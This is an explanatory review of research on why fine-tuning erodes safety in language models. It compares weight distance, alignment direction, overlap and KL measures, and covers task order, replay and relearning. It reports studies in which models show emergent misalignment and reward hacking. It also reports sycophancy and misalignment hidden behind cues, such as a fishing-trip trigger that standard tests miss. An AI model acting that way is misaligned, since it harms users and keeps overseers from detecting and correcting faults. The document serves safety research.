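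## Which measurement predicts the damage: weight distance, direction or change in behaviour?

Vaccine and Booster each did better in one paper than in the other, so a developer can't tell from the training method how well a model's safety will last. A measurement of the model itself would be more useful. If earlier training matters because of where it leaves the weights, some measurable property of those weights should predict how much a later run will harm the model. Researchers have tried measuring how far the weights move, in which direction they move, and how much the model's answers change.

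To explain why earlier training changes the damage, a measurement has to differ between models with different training histories, preferably before the harmful fine-tuning begins. It also has to work for damage to a model's values, but much of the evidence is about capabilities.

### How far the weights have moved

The best evidence for weight distance as a predictor comes from image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to sort the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes, then used various unlearning methods to make it forget 500 of them. They also trained a network from scratch without those 500, to show how a network behaves when it has never seen them. Retraining a language model for such a comparison is usually too expensive.

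The photographs to be forgotten were atypical, such as unusual pictures of aeroplanes. A network recognises a typical aeroplane whether or not it trained on that picture, so its accuracy on typical pictures can't show whether it has forgotten them. The network trained without the atypical aeroplanes classified just under 50% of them correctly.

Several unlearning methods also brought accuracy down to about 50%. The researchers then fine-tuned each network for ten passes through only the other 49,500 photographs. With some methods, accuracy on the forgotten photographs returned to nearly 100%. The network that had never trained on those photographs stayed at about 50%, so these methods had suppressed what the other networks had learned without removing it.

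Siddiqui and colleagues compared each unlearned network with the original, using weight distance and the loss barrier. The methods that failed most completely, including circuit breaking, moved the weights only a little. Methods that penalised large weights moved them further and resisted better. A loss barrier separated the original network from these more resistant ones, but not from the network produced by SCRUB, a method that failed.

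They then designed methods to separate the networks. One added random noise to every weight and retrained the network on the remaining photographs. Another rewarded distance from the original weights. A third used the barrier-making technique from *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, which produced a larger barrier than the other methods but little weight distance. Networks trained with the first two methods resisted relearning best, so weight distance predicted resistance better than barrier size did.

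This is a controlled test of the effect of training history, since all the networks came from the same original and went through the same later training. The measurement could also be made before that later training began. By analogy, the effects of safety training should last longer when it moves a language model's weights further. Sabbaghi and colleagues similarly found that safety lasted better when safety training moved a model further, though they measured that movement in KL divergence rather than weight distance.

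This analogy may not hold. The evidence is a ranking of about a dozen methods on small networks, and the later training was harmless. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new photographs. Distance may partly reflect general damage, because a network scrambled by noise has less of everything it learned left to recover.

The distance the later run moves the weights is a much worse predictor of damage. In Qwen2.5-7B, harmful fine-tuning moved the weights much less than ordinary fine-tuning did, but in a direction that soon destroyed the model's refusals. Distance also does not explain why longer pretraining made small models more fragile, since fine-tuning moved them all about equally far.

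### The alignment direction

A short move can do great harm if it goes the wrong way, so direction might be a better predictor. In *AsFT*, Yang and colleagues define the alignment direction as

*d* = *θ*aligned − *θ*unaligned

where the two sets of weights usually belong to the instruct and base versions of the same model. They measured how far they could move three models along this direction, and along one obtained from harmful fine-tuning, before safety failed. The table gives those distances in the paper's relative units. The last column shows how often each model gave harmful answers after ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, of which 10% were harmful and the rest were news classification.

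| Model | Tolerated move, alignment direction | Tolerated move, harmful direction | Harmful answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 17.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 32.0% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 49.2% |

The three models tolerated moves 13 to 67 times longer in the alignment direction than in the harmful one. But tolerance didn't predict which model fine-tuning would damage most, since Qwen tolerated the longest moves in both directions and still gave the most harmful answers after fine-tuning. Three models that differ in many ways are too few for a firm conclusion, but these results don't support using tolerance to compare models.

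Yang and colleagues found that harmful updates were almost orthogonal to the alignment direction, and they conclude that orthogonal movement endangers safety. That conclusion is too broad. Random directions are also nearly orthogonal to the alignment direction, and Peng and colleagues found that models stayed safe after moderate moves along them, so only some orthogonal directions can be dangerous.

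The comparison with random directions doesn't help much either. The average cosine similarity with the alignment direction (0 for a right angle, 1 for a perfect match) was 0.0006 for harmful updates and 0.0085 for random ones. Two independent random directions in a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix would typically have a similarity of about 0.0002. The figure for random updates is therefore the surprising one, because it is far higher than chance.

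AsFT itself adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

total loss = task loss + *λ* × (length of the part of the update orthogonal to *d*)²

With this penalty, the average rate of harmful answers across four models fell from 43.1% to 7.6%, and accuracy at the news task hardly changed. The alignment direction may not be the reason for the drop in harmful answers, however. If *d* is a single line, the penalty applies to nearly every possible movement, so it is close to an ordinary penalty on weight distance.

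The researchers also tried penalising movement along *d* instead, and harmful answers stayed common. That would happen even if *d* had nothing to do with safety, because the weights could still move in every other direction. Comparing AsFT with an equally strong penalty on total distance would show whether the direction matters.

### Looking for directions that affect only safety

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found no distinct set of directions for the safety learned in alignment training in five Llama and Qwen models. If such a set existed, a developer should be able to protect those directions and leave the rest free for new tasks.

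The researchers used singular value decomposition to rank the directions of the change that alignment training had made to each weight matrix by how much they contributed to that change. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics, on harmful answers, or on a mixture with 20% harmful data. Finally, they isolated the part of each fine-tuning update that lay in the top-ranked directions and compared it with the part in an equal number of random directions.

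The top directions contained about the same share of the harmful update as of the mathematical update, and no more than random directions did. Directions specific to safety should contain an unusually large share of the harmful update. However, the top directions had more effect on behaviour than random ones. The table shows Qwen2.5-1.5B after fine-tuning on the mixture, with harmfulness scored from 1 to 5.

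| Part of the update kept | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 1.55 |
| Random half of the directions | 52% | 1.68 |
| Top half of the alignment directions | 55% | 1.80 |
| All | 60% | 2.16 |

Updates along the top alignment directions made the model both better at mathematics and more harmful. Removing these directions reduced harmfulness, but mathematical ability fell by a matching amount. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update in these directions has a large effect.

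They also compared the main directions of different updates. All pairs overlapped more than expected by chance, but the mathematical and harmful updates overlapped more with each other than either did with the alignment update. When they replaced general alignment with training purely on safe answers, the safety update overlapped most with the mathematical one. If there were a shared safety region, the safety and harmful updates should have overlapped most, since both change how a model responds to dangerous requests.

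These results count strongly against finding a safety region by subtracting base weights from instruct weights. They are weaker evidence that no selective direction exists, because the method ranks directions by size and could miss a small change that matters a great deal to safety. The harmful direction that Chen and colleagues tested in Qwen2.5-7B was more selective, perhaps because they used harmful data to find it.

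### Why an update may change direction

Suppose a developer did know which directions mattered for safety and chose fine-tuning data whose gradient avoided them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that the model could still lose its safety, because the gradient changes direction as training proceeds. The argument has four steps:

1. Safety is sensitive to only a few directions in weight space. The Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to small weight changes, identifies them. A small move along one of these directions costs safety in proportion to its square.
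2. An update for an unrelated task initially avoids them. If 1,000 of 7 billion directions are sensitive, a random update has only about a seven-millionth of its squared length in them.
3. The loss surface for the new task is curved, so moving the weights changes the gradient. The new gradient can point partly into the sensitive directions even if the first one did not.
4. Movement into those directions then grows with the square of training time. Since the damage grows with the square of that movement, it grows with the fourth power of time.

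In symbols, the change in the weights after a short time *t* is approximately

*θ*(*t*) − *θ*(0) ≈ −*t* *g* + ½*t*² *Hg*

where *g* is the initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss and *H* is the matrix of its curvatures. The first term may have no component in the sensitive directions, but the second can.

A model with two weights illustrates this. Let *x* be a weight used for the new task and *y* one that safety depends on, both starting at 0, and let the fine-tuning loss be −*x* − 0.2*xy*. At first, training changes only *x*. Once *x* has grown, raising *y* also lowers the loss, so training increases *y* too, to roughly 0.1*t*² at time *t*. If the damage to safety is 50*y*², it is 0.5 at time 1 and about 8 at time 2, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about 16.

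Springer, Lee and colleagues call this decline structurally inevitable, but it follows only if the curvature of the fine-tuning loss steers the weights towards the sensitive directions. They assumed that it does and did not measure it, because the calculation required too much computation. The result also covers only early training. A simpler case applies to data that directly affect safety, as many harmful datasets presumably do. In that case, the damage starts immediately and grows with the square of time.

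The fourth-power curve starts almost flat and then climbs steeply, much as misalignment did in Schreiber and Goldstein's DeepSeek-V3.1 run. The rebound formula also predicts a slow start, so we can't use the shape of the curve to decide which theory is right.

The paper concludes that defences that steer updates away from sensitive directions give only temporary protection. That doesn't follow for a defence that removes the part of every update that lies in those directions, since the weights would never move along them. Such a defence could fail if the sensitive directions changed during training, but the main proof treats them as fixed.

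The researchers tested a related measurement, the overlap score. It measures the total weight change from a fine-tuning run, counting changes more heavily where the model's safe answers are more sensitive to them. The researchers estimated this sensitivity from 100 safe answers, then compared the scores with harmfulness on 520 dangerous requests, again rated from 1 to 5. The table gives the harmfulness ratings for some of their datasets.

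| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

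With full fine-tuning, bad medical and financial advice had overlap scores similar to those of openly harmful answers, while ordinary datasets scored much lower. But the score did not predict all of the damage. The selected Alpaca examples did not score clearly higher than harmless data, although they made both models much more harmful. The mathematics problems also counted as low-overlap data, yet they made Qwen nearly as harmful as the medical advice did. With LoRA, which most emergent misalignment studies use, there was no clear relationship between overlap and harmfulness.

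In the Llama column for LoRA, fine-tuning on summaries and mathematics left the model no more harmful than before, which also contradicts the claim that safety loss is unavoidable. The overlap score requires the finished weight change, so a developer could compute it before testing the model's safety but not before training.

### How much the model's answers change

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that forgetting depends on how far fine-tuning moves a model's output distribution on the new task. They measure this as the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, using only prompts from that task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this is surprising because a measurement on new-task prompts predicts forgetting on old tasks that those prompts don't test.

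The idea came from comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, with dozens of training settings. When the two methods reached similar scores on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had kept more of their other abilities, even though their training included no explicit penalty for moving away from the original model.

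To find out why, the researchers ran a much smaller experiment. They trained a three-layer network to recognise handwritten digits and clothes, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, such as "8" for a picture of a 4, so many different sets of answers were equally accurate. The researchers measured forgetting as the network's loss of accuracy on clothes.

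They could also calculate the ideal labels for supervised fine-tuning, those that reach full accuracy with the smallest KL divergence from the original network. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the network gives a probability of 0.3 to "4", 0.1 to "8" and 0.6 to odd digits. The ideal labels keep the 3 to 1 ratio between "4" and "8", so 75% are "4" and 25% are "8". These labels diverge from the original output by log(1/0.4), or about 0.92 nats. Labelling every such picture "8" would be just as accurate, but the divergence would be log(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats.

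Supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used the ideal labels, but more when it used arbitrary correct labels. The training method therefore affected forgetting mainly by determining which answers the network learned. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning produced a network that did equally well.

The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measurement explained in the small experiment, using a quadratic curve.

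| Measurement | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, averaged over the original model's answers | 96% |
| KL divergence, averaged over the fine-tuned model's answers | 93% |
| Total variation, another distance between outputs | 80% |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 58% |
| Weight change, largest stretch (spectral norm) | 58% |
| Change in internal activity | 52–55% |
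| Weight change, sum of absolute differences | 34% |

The Fisher-weighted measure closely resembles the overlap score, since both weight each change by how much it affects earlier behaviour. It was a better predictor than the plain sum of weight changes but a far worse one than KL divergence. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation, a weaker result that Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in their estimates.

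They acknowledge that they don't know why a larger change on the new task should disrupt old abilities, or whether the relationship holds in the largest models. Their tests of forgetting covered general knowledge, common sense, programming and following instructions. The closest they came to testing values was TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions.

### Why a model's own answers are safer to learn from

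Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it has just written, known as on-policy data, while supervised fine-tuning usually trains it on answers from other sources. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) independently found that this difference explains most of the gap in forgetting between the two methods. They trained four Llama and Qwen models on instruction-following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then measured the average drop in performance on other tasks, including two safety tests.

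Supervised fine-tuning could cause much more forgetting than GRPO. Training Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge this way raised its score by 11.1 percentage points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5. GRPO raised the score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks. Removing GRPO's penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference in most cases. A simpler form of reinforcement learning produced smaller gains but also caused little forgetting.

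One explanation uses a graph of the probability a model gives to each possible answer, with one hump for what the model already knows and another for the new task. Supervised fine-tuning penalises the model for giving low probability to a target answer, so the model spreads probability to cover the new hump and may take some from the old one. Reinforcement learning adjusts the answers the model already gives, so it can move a separate hump towards the new task and leave the old one in place.

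This works only if the model has a separate hump to move. In a simulation where it had just one, reinforcement learning lost slightly more of the old knowledge than supervised fine-tuning, 0.70 against 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. With two humps, supervised fine-tuning lost 0.12 and reinforcement learning lost almost nothing. Earlier training might reduce forgetting by giving the model something close to the new task to adjust. That would fit with what *The Finetuner's Fallacy* found, that models forget less when they have already trained on the subject, but the simulation is too simple to establish this explanation.

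One result in the paper fits poorly with the KL account. The researchers had each original model write answers, then trained it on the correct ones, and this caused severe forgetting. In theory, these answers are the ideal labels from the digit experiment, because discarding a model's wrong answers gives the accurate distribution closest to its own. There was little or no forgetting when the researchers had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

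The ideal distribution is evidently not enough if a model trains repeatedly on a fixed sample from it. The model may overfit the sample and move much further than the theory assumes. Chen, Razin and colleagues also report that forgetting did not always follow KL divergence from the original model in their experiments, so the 96% figure from the small network is a poor guide to how well KL divergence predicts forgetting in general.

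On-policy training can still teach a model harmful behaviour. When Khursheed and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-20b for harmful answers, it learned to give them but showed almost no broad misalignment. We might expect this if training a model on its own answers limits the side effects, but the study had no supervised run on the same harmful answers for comparison.

### Choosing between the measurements

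The table compares the measurements on the points that matter for training history.

| Measurement | Tested on values? | Available before the later run? | Tested on models with different histories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight distance covered by earlier training | No | Yes | Yes, in image classifiers |
| Weight distance covered by the later run | Yes, and it did poorly | No | Yes, and it missed the difference |
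| Tolerance in a harmful direction | Yes, on refusals | Yes, given some harmful data | Only in released models |
| Overlap score | Yes, on harmful requests | No | No |
| KL divergence on the new task | Barely | No, but during it | No |

KL divergence has best predicted lost capabilities across different runs on the same model. A developer can also track it during training and stop when it gets too high. But it measures how much a model's answers have changed, not whether they have become worse. Training on careful or reckless medical advice might change a model's answers to medical questions by the same amount, but only the reckless advice would be likely to cause misalignment elsewhere. To predict damage to a model's values, a developer would also need to know what the model is learning from the new answers.

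Tolerance in a harmful direction is the most promising measurement for predicting damage to a model's values. It uses the kind of data that does the damage, and it can show refusals failing while other abilities survive. Nobody has shown that it can rank models by vulnerability, and the results for the three models in *AsFT* don't indicate that it can. A short trial run on harmful data would be a more direct test, but it could also be misleading, because misalignment sometimes appears only later in a run.

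Of these measurements, only the distance the weights moved during earlier training has predicted the effect of training history in a controlled experiment, and that experiment used photographs. An equivalent test for values would start from one base model and give several copies safety training that moved their weights by different amounts but left them equally safe. If the copies whose weights had moved furthest stayed safest after the same harmful fine-tuning, distance would be a useful warning sign for language models too. Measuring KL divergence during that fine-tuning would show whether the other copies lost more safety because their answers changed more, or lost more for the same amount of change.

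## What a covered stage leaves behind, and whether order matters

Later training can make the effects of an earlier stage seem to disappear. For example, a model that gave hostile answers may pass a safety test after more fine-tuning, or a model that refused dangerous requests may start answering them. If the later stage erased the earlier one, a developer could judge the model by its current behaviour and ignore its history. Researchers have tested whether this erasure happens by reversing the order of the stages, changing the test, or repeating an earlier stage to see how fast the model relearns it.

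### Safety first or safety last

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on a safety task and then a capability task, or the other way round. The capability tasks were school science questions and two sets of common-sense questions. Two of the safety tasks were labelling statements as toxic or not, and answering questions without relying on social stereotypes. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each task lost when it came first.

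| Capability task | Safety task | Capability lost | Safety lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Toxicity | 0.10 | 6.87 |
| Science | Stereotypes | 1.02 | 43.45 |
| Common sense, multiple choice | Toxicity | −0.05 | 3.98 |
| Common sense, multiple choice | Stereotypes | 16.87 | 46.85 |
| Common sense, yes or no | Toxicity | 9.29 | 38.05 |
| Common sense, yes or no | Stereotypes | 7.37 | 13.52 |

The safety task lost more in every pair, including three with a dialogue task. But the comparison understates the damage to some capability tasks, because their scores started closer to chance. For example, accuracy on the yes-or-no questions fell only 9 points after toxicity training, from about 61% to 52%, but 52% is close to guessing, so the model had lost nearly everything it had learned.

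The format of the answers may also matter more than whether a task concerns safety. Multiple-choice training lowered scores on the stereotype questions, which are also multiple choice, by 43 to 47 points, but lowered scores on toxicity labeling by only 4 to 7. Yes-or-no training lowered toxicity labeling scores more than stereotype scores. Some of the stereotype questions can't be answered from the information given, and the right choice is to say so. Science questions always have a definite answer, so training on them may teach a model to stop choosing "can't answer".

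Ung and colleagues attribute the forgetting to sharpness. Two of the three safety tasks left the model in a sharper part of the loss surface, and sharpness accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting, though across only six tasks. After the model forgot its safety training, retraining on 5% of the safety data brought accuracy almost back to its original level.

### Six orders of three tasks

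In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B instruct models, which already had safety training, on three harmless tasks. The tasks were completing code, summarising German text and answering science questions, and the study tested all six possible orders. The table shows how many of 240 harmful requests each model answered after all three tasks.

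| Order of tasks | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 5.8% |
| Science, summaries, code | 57.9% | 19.6% |
| Science, code, summaries | 62.5% | 27.9% |
| Summaries, science, code | 67.1% | 24.6% |
| Code, science, summaries | 73.8% | 33.8% |
| Summaries, code, science | 74.6% | 52.1% |
| Code, summaries, science | 76.2% | 43.3% |

Every order made both models less safe, and the average result was worse the later the science questions came. The researchers trained with most orders only once, but they repeated the last one with three random seeds, and the results varied by only a few points.

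The final task had a strong influence, and its effect depended on where the model started. Training on code raised Llama's rate from 5.8% to 30.4% when code came first, but lowered it from 38.8% to 24.6% when code followed summaries and science. Each task seems to move the rate towards a level specific to that task, which would give the last task the most influence.

The earlier tasks may have changed Llama's starting rate of harmful answers without making it more sensitive to the science questions, although the increases in percentage points suggest otherwise. Training on the science questions raised the rate by 4.6 points when it came first, and by 12.9 and 21.7 points when it came last. The difference is smaller in odds, which the science training multiplied by 1.9 when it came first and by 1.7 and 2.5 when it came last. The multiplier in the alignment formula from Huang and colleagues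 implies that the same push would move a model that answers 30% of harmful requests about four times as far as one that answers 6%.

### Replaying safety examples

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then added 500 safety examples to the 5,000 examples in each task. These were 350 harmful requests paired with refusals and 150 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. In one version, they trained the model on the written answers. In the other, they used the examples for distillation, which trains the model to keep the original model's scores for each possible next token. The table gives averages over three of the orders. The harmless requests in the table resemble dangerous ones.

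| Safety examples | Mistral, harmful answered | Mistral, harmless refused | Llama, harmful answered | Llama, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| None | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Written answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Distillation mostly preserved each model's behavior, including Mistral's tendency to help with harmful requests and Llama's tendency to refuse harmless ones. The written answers made Mistral far safer than it had ever been, but it then refused two-thirds of the difficult harmless requests. Scores on the three tasks were similar with and without replay, so they didn't reflect these refusals.

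Replay also removed most of the effect of order. With both methods together, the final rate of harmful answers ranged from 6.2% to 8.8% for Mistral and from 0.8% to 2.1% for Llama across all six orders. Without replay, the range was 18 percentage points wide for Mistral and 33 for Llama.

A model that still refuses after replay may not be refusing in the same way. The researchers found the direction in Llama's internal activity that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Before they removed it, the original model, the distilled version and the version trained on written answers each refused at least 97% of the test prompts. Removing it eliminated 69% of refusals in the original model and 71% in the distilled version, but only 6% in the version trained on written answers. Training on written answers may have given Llama a new way to refuse, or the old mechanism may have moved to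 a direction or layer that the researchers didn't examine.

### Misalignment behind a cue

Fine-tuning can leave an old mechanism in place, as Lubana and colleagues found with image classifiers. Dubiński and colleagues looked for the same effect in emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary requests with helpful, harmless answers. The model then gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions only 0.1% of the time, and its score on a truthfulness test was close to the original model's.

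The researchers asked the same questions again with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. The model still gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. The paper calls this substantial, but the rate across all eight was 0.41%. If all the misaligned answers came from those two questions, about 1.6% of the answers to them were misaligned. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. They found the same pattern in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and with a different set of benign requests.

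Much more misalignment remained when the researchers mixed the two kinds of data than when they trained on them in sequence. With 20% insecure code and 80% benign conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions but 22.3% with the coding prompt. With 90% insecure code, the rate with the coding prompt was 25.0%. Benign data therefore seems to remove more of the hidden misalignment when it comes afterwards, though the researchers did not match the amount of data in the two experiments. One possible reason is that the model can learn from a mixture when to behave badly and when to behave well.

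If a model's history is unknown, a clean result on standard questions is weak evidence that nobody trained it on harmful data. A tester who doesn't know what the data contained is unlikely to guess which cue to test. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

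Guessing the cue may not be enough to detect the misalignment either. At a rate of 0.41%, a tester who used the right prompt and sampled 100 answers would see no misaligned answer about two-thirds of the time. The tester would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one. Dubiński and colleagues suggest making standard tests as broad as possible, or using tools that search for odd behaviour linked to the structure of the training data. They acknowledge that broader tests may not reliably find an unknown cue.

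Safety training can also reduce misalignment more on some types of task than on others. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training on chats removed misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the model worked as an agent.

### Relearning an earlier stage

Even if no prompt brings out the old behaviour, it may return quickly with more training. Huang and colleagues describe a rehearsal priming effect, in which a model relearns material from an earlier stage faster than it first learned it, even after a later stage has reversed the behaviour.

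They tested it in three stages. For safety, for example, they trained a model on safe answers, then on unsafe ones, then on safe ones again. The first stage lasted 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 steps. A model with a longer first stage might still be a little safer when the third stage began, which would give it a head start. To prevent this, they started the third stage from the point in the second at which the model's score had returned to its original level:

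1. They tested the model every 128 steps of the second stage to find roughly where its score came back to the original level.
2. They then tested every single step in that interval and picked the closest match.
3. They required the match to be within 0.5 percentage points for safety and film reviews, and within 3 points for emergent misalignment, where the test was much smaller.

They repeated this matching for each of three random seeds. Although all the models started the third stage with nearly the same score, those with longer first stages relearned faster. This held for safe answers, harmful advice, and both positive and negative film reviews.

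Their theory explains how models with equal scores can learn at different speeds. A safety score measures how often a model answers safely, but not which safe answers it gives most often. Suppose two models each answer safely 20% of the time, and the new training data always use the same safe answer. In the first model, that answer makes up 80% of the safe answers, and a single alternative makes up the rest. In the second, it is one of ten equally likely safe answers. If both models spread their unsafe answers evenly over four options, then under the simplest version of the formula, the first model becomes safer about three times as fast.

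Safety training left a trace in the models' probabilities for the earlier safe answers, and that trace supports this point. In one run, 128 steps of safety training left a trace about two-thirds as large as 1,024 steps did. Training on harmful advice also left a trace, though in some runs the trace didn't grow steadily with the length of the first stage.

A model that has lost its safety training may recover it quickly, but one that learned harmful behaviour and was then corrected may also become misaligned again quickly. Two models that behave equally well can therefore differ in how vulnerable they are to the next harmful run. The researchers matched the starting scores and varied only the length of the first stage, so the results are good evidence that training history matters beyond its effect on current behaviour. However, they did not test an equally long first stage on unrelated data,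 which would show how much of the speed-up depends on the particular material learned.

### When response length imitates recovery

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that a simple flaw in the data can make recovery look deeper than it is. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice for the same questions, then on the risky advice again. They also ran the reverse sequence, starting and ending with safe advice.

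Training on the risky advice made the model misaligned, but training on about 40 safe examples realigned it. After the full safe stage, a second round of risky advice had little effect, so realignment initially seemed to have made the model resistant.

The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. They conclude that length largely explained the apparently instant and lasting recovery. The paper is clearer about whether the recovery lasted than about how fast it happened. According to the abstract, rapid realignment largely disappeared once they controlled for length, but the description of the corrected experiment still mentions realignment soon afterwards.

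The study doesn't establish why length had this effect. Longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, so 40 long examples can amount to more training than 40 short ones. They also leave more room for warnings and qualifications, which a judge model may score as safe. The study used one model and mainly one dataset. It reproduced the initial misalignment, so it challenges claims about recovery more than the existence of emergent misalignment.

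Of the other studies in this section, Ung and colleagues come closest to controlling for this problem, because all their tasks except dialogue use short, fixed answers, such as a single letter in a standard sentence. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado matched the number of updates and the way they formed batches when comparing replay methods, but not answer length. Code, summaries and science answers may differ greatly in length, which could partly explain why the science questions did the most harm. Bach and colleagues had already found that examples with very short answers tend to damage safety more.

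Dubiński and colleagues mainly compare two prompts given to the same trained model, so the length of the training answers can't by itself explain why one prompt brings out more misalignment. The length could still affect how much misalignment the benign stage appeared to remove.

Huang and colleagues matched their models by score, not by answer length. A model with a longer first stage also had more practice writing answers of a certain length and style, which could have helped it relearn them. The film reviews are the best check on this because the positive and negative examples come from the same website and are presumably similar in length. The effect appeared in both directions there, so length probably isn't the whole explanation.

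### Training a model to agree with itself

The middle stage in these experiments either was meant to change a model's values or was unrelated to them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) is about a stage that seems neutral. Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers when the wording or the sampling method changes. It needs few human-written answers, because the model supplies its own. In one method, the model writes three answers and then trains on the one it is most confident in.

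Africa and Mani fine-tuned open models to have one of four faults, then applied seven consistency methods and measured whether the fault grew or shrank. The faults were emergent misalignment, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), reliance on spurious correlations, and sycophancy, which they tested by having users propose wrong answers to arithmetic problems. The table gives the share of runs in which the fault shrank. The last two columns show results for methods that train a model to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it would without the cue, by matching either its answers or its internal activity.

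| Inherited fault | All methods | Matching answers | Matching internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | 95% | 95% |
| Reward hacking | 63% | 95% | 100% |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Sycophancy | 25% | 35% | 10% |

The same kind of training therefore tended to weaken two faults and strengthen a third. These percentages count runs, and the change in a run could be small. Matching internal activity lowered reward hacking by an average of 55.2 percentage points and raised sycophancy by 18.8. But in a control where the model trained on its own most likely answers, emergent misalignment fell in 80% of runs, by an average of only 0.8 points.

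That control also lowered reward hacking but didn't increase sycophancy. Africa and Mani infer that training on self-written answers is enough to weaken some faults, while choosing or revising those answers strengthens sycophancy. They suggest that sycophancy survives because it is a stable habit, with answers nearly always following the same pattern of agreement and praise, whereas reward hacking takes many different forms. Their evidence is that the answers of a small and a large model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Because this compares two models, it is only indirect evidence of how stable the habit is within a single model.

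On a separate test of harmful requests, the models' average score for harmful compliance rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 afterwards. The score rose in 489 of 494 runs. A stage that reduced emergent misalignment could therefore still weaken refusals.

Earlier post-training also affected the outcome. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base versions of Llama 3.1 but changed it by only −0.2 points in the instruct versions. The instruct versions had been through several kinds of post-training, so the comparison can't show which of them prevented the increase.
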